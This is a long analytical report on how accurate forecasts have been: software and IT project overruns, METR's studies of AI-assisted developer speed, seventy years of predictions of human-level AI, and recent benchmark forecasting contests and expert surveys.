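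The RAND result supports the idea that technical novelty makes estimates worse, but novelty may not be the only cause. Firms competing for a weapons contract gain by promising an early date and a low price, and the more speculative the weapon, the harder it is for the buyer to challenge those promises.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), compared IT with 22 other project types and found it uniquely risky on cost, mainly because of its tail of extreme cost overruns. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the sample as 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, with nuclear power, roads and wind farms among the others. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* suggests bespokeness as one explanation, meaning that organisations build IT systems to order instead of assembling them from standard, repeated modules. The data are consistent with this explanation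 but do not prove it. Bespokeness also differs from scientific difficulty, since a customised payroll system can be one of a kind without containing any unsolved problem.

The 2022 paper describes a mechanism that could apply to both software and research projects. It simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no links to others, while one was linked to 25 others and another to 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran, and the overrun spread to every component connected to it. Across 5,000 runs, total costs had a power-law tail. A research problem on which everything else depends could delay a project in the same way. However, the simulation assumed that a single component could overrun by up to 280 times its planned cost and that a few components were extremely well connected, so it shows only that this mechanism could produce a heavy tail.

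Projects with unsolved problems probably overrun more, but none of these studies gives a reliable figure for how much more. The large IT datasets sort projects by type, size and cost, so a forecaster who wants to compare AI with software projects that required a discovery cannot pick those projects out.

Abandoned projects also make the comparison harder, because a project that never finishes has no overrun ratio. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues left terminated projects out of the 2022 sample because organisations rarely track the final performance of such projects, and noted that including them would have made the record worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data, and those firms may also manage projects better than most. If teams abandon hard research projects more often than routine ones, leaving out abandoned projects improves the apparent record of research the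 most.

A median, unlike a mean, can include abandoned projects by treating them as later than every finished one. If one project in five never finishes, the median for all projects is the point by which 62.5% of the finished ones were done (0.5 ÷ 0.8). In the earlier worked example, this raises the median for a 12-month plan from 15.6 to 18.3 months.

### How well developers judge the time that AI saves

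All of these records predate current AI tools, which might shorten software projects and make the old overrun ratios too high for new projects. That depends on how much time the tools save and whether planners estimate the saving correctly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied both in early 2025.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The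 researchers also asked outside experts to forecast the result.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 46 minutes with it. It actually took them 71 minutes, but even after doing the work, they believed it had taken 48.

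The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to early-2025 tools used by experts on large, familiar codebases with high standards. Becker and colleagues warned that it did not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

Later data point toward a speed-up but are also consistent with no effect. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

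METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only weak evidence of how much more.

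The developers' expectations may still have been somewhat informative, as the thesis students' predictions were. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People now report much larger gains than either experiment measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Workers may use AI for many extra tasks that are quick but not very important, which would explain some of the difference. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could check the public output of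 two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. The survey covered different people, using newer tools, than the trial did, so the gap between a threefold gain and the measured 18% is not an estimate of error.

The 2025 trial shows that skilled people can misjudge how a tool changes the time their work takes, even right after using it. It does not measure how late they finish projects, because the developers were comparing two ways of doing a short task, not promising a delivery date months ahead. They could be wrong about the difference and still estimate the total time accurately. The result matters for deadlines when a team shortens its schedule because it expects AI to save time. If a team plans for a 24% saving and gets none, its work will take about 1.3 times as long as planned, even if it made no other mistake.

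### Overrun ratios for software and IT

The ratios below divide actual by estimated cost, effort or duration.

| Class | Sample | Measure | Typical ratio | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, reviewed by Moløkken and Jørgensen | Ten surveys | Cost and effort | Mean 1.3–1.4 | 60–80% of projects overran on effort or schedule |
| Software, Jenkins and colleagues | 72 projects | Schedule | 1.22 | 65% late |
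| Software at one company, Little | 106 projects | Schedule | Mean 2.0 | Slowest about 6.7 |
| IT, Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 projects | Cost | Mean 1.27 | One in six averaged 3.0 |
| IT, Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 projects | Cost | Median 1.0, mean 1.8 | Power law, α = 2.3; highest 280 |
| IT, Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 962 projects | Schedule | Median about 1.5 among those more than 8% late | Power law, α = 3.3 |

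## Dated forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s

Most software projects don't require solving an open scientific problem, so their overruns are only an indirect guide to AI timelines. Forecasts of AI itself are a closer comparison, and researchers have been making them for seventy years. The famous early ones were much too optimistic, but some were also vaguer than their reputation suggests, and a journalist may have invented at least one.

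### Dartmouth and Simon's list

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Ten people would spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four predicted that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the right scientists worked on them together for a summer.

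It is hard to say whether this forecast failed, because it was for an advance rather than a solution, and it didn't define what would count as an advance. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell brought a program to the workshop that proved theorems in logic, which might count, but they had written most of it before they arrived.

Simon was more specific in a talk in 1957, which he and Newell published the next year. He made four predictions for the following ten years:

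| Predicted by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | No agreed date, though by the 1990s a program was writing imitation Bach that fooled some listeners |
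| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened |

The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of 10, or 4.0 times as long as forecast. The theorem prediction took 3.9 times as long, if the Robbins conjecture counts as important.

None of these items is human-level AI, but many researchers then thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggests that this belief encouraged some of the optimism. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a forecaster who correctly predicted the 1997 date for chess could have been badly wrong about human-level AI.

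### What the founders forecast in the 1960s

In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can keep a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon seems to have made a bold capability forecast, which failed, and a more modest adoption forecast.

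Minsky's forecasts are harder to date. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and the word "may" makes that impossible to refute. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and he was wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

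The mathematician I. J. Good made several unusually precise forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for an explosion of machine intelligence. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his date had moved 16 years later, and the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

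### The disputed quotation from *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. It quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

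Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Minsky denied making the statement as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said Darrach described seeing the robot, Shakey, hurry from office to office even though nobody had demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

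Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are unclear. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, when the optimism of the 1960s was already an embarrassment. A fair record of AI forecasts should leave the quotation out because the evidence that he said it is poor.

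### How widespread the early optimism was

The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, and that this had seemed plausible at the time. But Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention when their authors expected human-level AI. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about dates, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

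Some people were cautious. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that people and computers would work as partners for fifteen years, but said the figure might be "10 or 500". Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had had only qualified success, and that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the time, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

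The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a survey from 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Time from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

So a date within twenty years was a minority view. But about 59% of these specialists gave dates within 50 years, or by 2022, and nearly all of those dates were too early by any usual standard. We can't tell from the survey how optimistic the field was in 1960, because some of the early disappointments had already happened by 1972.

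In 1960 the founders had no record of failed AI forecasts to ignore, so their errors were not the planning fallacy. By the late 1970s researchers had such a record, and they became much more careful. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the work still needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take from five to 500 years.

### The Fifth Generation project

The next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about **expert systems** rather than human-level AI. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task, such as configuring a computer order, and companies were starting to make money from them. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

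The Fifth Generation plan had a budget and an end date, so its date is a project deadline rather than a capability forecast. The main programme ended in 1992. By then it had produced parallel computers and software for logical inference, but not the machines its planners had hoped would hold a conversation in ordinary language. The project closed without reaching its most ambitious goals, so it belongs with the abandoned projects and has no overrun ratio.

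Muehlhauser thinks it is mostly a mistake to count the 1980s as a second failed prediction of human-level AI, as people sometimes do. A search for published forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power, not the success of expert systems. Senior researchers also tried to restrain expectations. The term "AI winter", meaning a collapse in funding and interest, comes from a 1984 panel where they warned that one would follow if the field kept overselling itself.

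### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He had to use his judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years", because thirty years could be the end of a range or the expected date.

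The forecasts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it.

The second claim is that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too distant for the forecast to be proved wrong soon. The forecasts fit this claim better than the first. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and added nothing to AI forecasting.

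The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reported in 2016 that the database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column called "expert authority", which marked forecasts that relied on expert judgment without giving further reasons. As a result, an AI researcher who argued from a model counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and three others were counted in both groups because they had given reasons for one forecast but not for another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

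The comparison of experts with non-experts is therefore invalid, but the other results don't depend on that column. The forecasts still differ by decades and show no link with the forecasters' life expectancy, and 34 of the 95 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

Even so, the cluster at around twenty years is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because many of the forecasts were recent. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Someone who told Kruel that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037, which is still in the future, so the forecast can't yet be counted as wrong.

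Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 15 failed predictions were spread in much the same way as the rest, and took this as a sign that recent forecasts might share the same biases. But only a forecast with a fairly early date could have failed by 2012. A 1970 forecast of AI in 2070 could not have been in that group, whether its reasoning was good or bad.

### Who makes the forecasts

After the correction, Armstrong reanalysed the data by forecasters' occupation. He separated researchers in **artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, who work directly on machines with broad human-like abilities, from other AI researchers.

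| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, and their forecasts looked more like those of futurists. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are unreliable.

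One explanation is selection, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose thirty students are choosing a field, and ten expect human-level AI in 20 years, ten in 40 and ten in 80. If six of the first group, three of the second and one of the third become AGI researchers, the median forecast is 40 years among all thirty students but 20 years among the researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

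Publication also favors early dates, because they are more newsworthy than late ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that the selection of optimists into a field moves its median forecast earlier by around two decades, and that statements people volunteer are less than a decade more optimistic than their survey answers. These figures are rough judgments, not measurements. Selection doesn't prove that the outsiders are right, because AGI researchers may also know something that other people don't. The table can't separate the two explanations.

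Forecasters also mean different things by human-level AI. In Kruel's interviews, one researcher took it to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, while another wanted to know when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. Some of the disagreement in the database probably comes from these different definitions.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

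Asking forecasters the same question in different years tests the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If the saying were true, the predicted date would move one year later each year.

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents forecast the arrival of **high-level machine intelligence**, which the surveys define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of such machines. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

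| Survey | Respondents | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

If the horizon had stayed at 45 years, the forecast in the 2024 survey would have been 2069 instead of 2042. The series as a whole contradicts the old saying, although the last two rows alone might seem to support it because both horizons are close to twenty years.

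*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. A decade later, AI Impacts' respondents gave dates in the same range. The two groups are different, but this comparison also shows no sign that the predicted date moves later as time passes.

The biggest drop, of about 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023, when much more capable chatbots had just appeared. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals, so some of the drop could reflect different respondents. AI Impacts leaves out a 2019 survey by other researchers because it reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

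The wording of the question seems to matter more than the choice of respondents. The surveys also include a question about when every occupation will be fully automatable. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives 2047 for tasks but 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 survey the occupation date was 2098, still 56 years after the task date, and the researchers could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which would give a later date than the headline figure.

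The occupation date also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098. Researchers give inconsistent dates for the two versions of the question, but both dates have moved earlier.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because the survey draws its sample from conferences where those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024 and predate the past two years of progress.

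Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and can revise their answers at any time, don't fit the saying either. The site's median dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later, but they would have moved steadily later if forecasters had always put it twenty years away.

### What a missed date proves

The record of AI forecasts may look worse than it is, because until human-level AI arrives, the only error anyone can observe is a date that was too early. A forecast was too early if its date has passed and the predicted machine doesn't exist, but nobody can tell yet whether forecasts with future dates are too early, too late or right.

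If a group's forecasts were spread evenly from 2010 to 2070 and human-level AI arrived in 2040, the group would be unbiased, because half of its dates would be too early and half too late. Yet by October 2026 more than a quarter of the dates would have passed, and all of those forecasts would have failed. The failure of every expired forecast is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Bias should be judged by how many of the original forecasts have expired and by how much they missed.

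The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will not have failed, because it implied a 90% chance of that outcome. Simon made his twenty-year forecast without allowing for the chance that it would be wrong.

After a forecast's date has passed, it can be unclear whether the forecast was wrong. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI is looser than the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task.

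This hardly matters for the forecasts of the 1960s. Simon forecast 20 years, and 66 had passed by 2026, so his overrun ratio is at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3 even if today's systems count as a success. Good's 1962 forecast gave 16 years, so its ratio is at least 64 ÷ 16 = 4.0. But people remember Simon and Good partly because they were so wrong, just as they remember the Sydney Opera House, so these ratios are not a good reason to multiply the latest survey's 18 years by 3 or 4, which would give 54 or 72.

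The 1972 survey is a fairer comparison because it included cautious forecasters as well as bold ones. If the answers in its middle group were evenly spread, the median forecast was about 42 years, or roughly 2014. By 2026, 54 years had passed without human-level AI, about 1.3 times the median forecast. That ratio is a lower bound, and it will keep rising until human-level AI arrives.

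## Forecasts of AI milestones, benchmark scores and the pace of progress

Forecasts of milestones short of human-level AI can prove too late as well as too early, because AI has already reached many of these milestones, often before the predicted date. These are still capability forecasts, but they look one to ten years ahead instead of several decades, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

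### Narrow tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated the year by which AI would have an even chance of doing each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions in 2022. In June 2023, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared both sets of estimates with what had happened by then.

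| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Answer easily looked-up factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
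| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | No |

The 2016 dates held up well. Alexander counts six that were too early and six that were too late, and Angry Birds was the only task that the researchers had been 90% sure AI would manage by then and it hadn't. (The years in his table actually give seven or eight dates that were too early, depending on whether half a year counts as a miss.)

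These counts depend on deciding when AI has done a task, which Alexander calls hard and subjective. He lists two tasks, transcribing speech as well as a human and building a 3D model from a video, as done in his table for the 2016 survey but as not done in his table for the 2022 survey. Without them, AI beat the 2016 dates on four tasks instead of six. The wording of the tasks is part of the problem, since "as well as a human" doesn't specify which human or how good the recording is.

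The 2022 dates did much worse. By June 2023 AI had done nine of the tasks, all before the predicted year. Errors could only run in that direction so far, because the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024. But eight of the nine tasks fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. A task forecast to take five years but done in three months has an overrun ratio of 0.05.

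Some researchers also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. The program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 the median forecast for that task was 2027.

Alexander suggests that people tend to answer such questions with a number of years from now instead of a calendar date. They give a task that sounds moderately hard five to ten years, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median predicted date moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. In 2016 this habit did little harm because the moderately hard tasks were in fact five to ten years away.

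The researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. The correlation between the order they predicted in 2022 and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.77 between predicted and actual days in the thesis study. At a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, Kahneman and Tversky's formula would give every task nearly the same date.

The largest errors since then have been in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years. By October, OpenAI had also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Todd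 had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### Two early contests on benchmark scores

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers can score their models. Forecasters only have to predict a score, which avoids most of the argument about whether AI has reached a milestone.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran an early forecasting contest in 2021. He paid forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on another benchmark, which tests whether small changes to an image can fool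 a model.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics and some of them **superforecasters**, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On four AI questions, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

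| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single outcome with a probability of 20% is not very surprising. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters'. The questions were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. AI systems have continued to improve on the Olympiad. Several got a perfect score in July 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of their own predictions.

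The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So a general tendency to underrate new technology can't explain the AI results, and a forecaster who used "technology forecasts" as the reference class would have corrected the AI forecasts in the wrong direction.

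The tournament also compared people with two simple outside views, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Over all the resolved questions, individual participants did not beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend. This is a good result for the outside view, though many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on MATH.

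The forecaster Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander cites, made a similar comparison for yes-or-no questions. He tested 1,373 Metaculus forecasts against a rule that predicts an event from how often it has happened so far. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on his scoring scale over all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The margin may be smaller because the AI questions were harder.

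### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a more recent survey. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Actual |
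|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

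The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For each benchmark, about 130 to 150 of them gave a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result, and 70% to 87% of the ranges did, depending on the benchmark. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the actual figure.

These people were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of the 73% who said they had some experience in AI, most had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, well before the 2042 to 2061 dates in AI Impacts' surveys, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. On the whole, the group did not overestimate a year's progress, as its early dates might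 have led one to expect.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their median was about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two groups' medians. o3 later scored only about 19% in Epoch AI's own tests, so the people who answered after the announcement had started from a figure that was too high.

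Epoch AI found that some of the forecasters who explained their Cybench answers had not extended the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Nobody has a clear explanation for the overestimate on SWE-bench. OSWorld is a poor test of the forecasters because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the final score comes from a different version of the benchmark.

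The forecasters' largest error was underestimating revenue, a measure of AI adoption. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold in a year. The same forecasters overestimated another of AI's effects outside the laboratory, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

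Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The first group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The first group did make some different forecasts, such as higher scores on FrontierMath. But two people can also agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor measure of progress toward it, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. In the persuasion tournament, too, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks.

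### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The AI Digest forecasters followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or staff at policy institutes rather than people who build AI.

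In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

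A reader of that report pointed out that the hard section contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all four combined. The forecast was still far off, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than it appears from the scores.

More of the panel's questions have resolved since, or are already past the forecast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several with the latest figures in October 2026:

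| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
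| FrontierMath, 2030 | 97% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |

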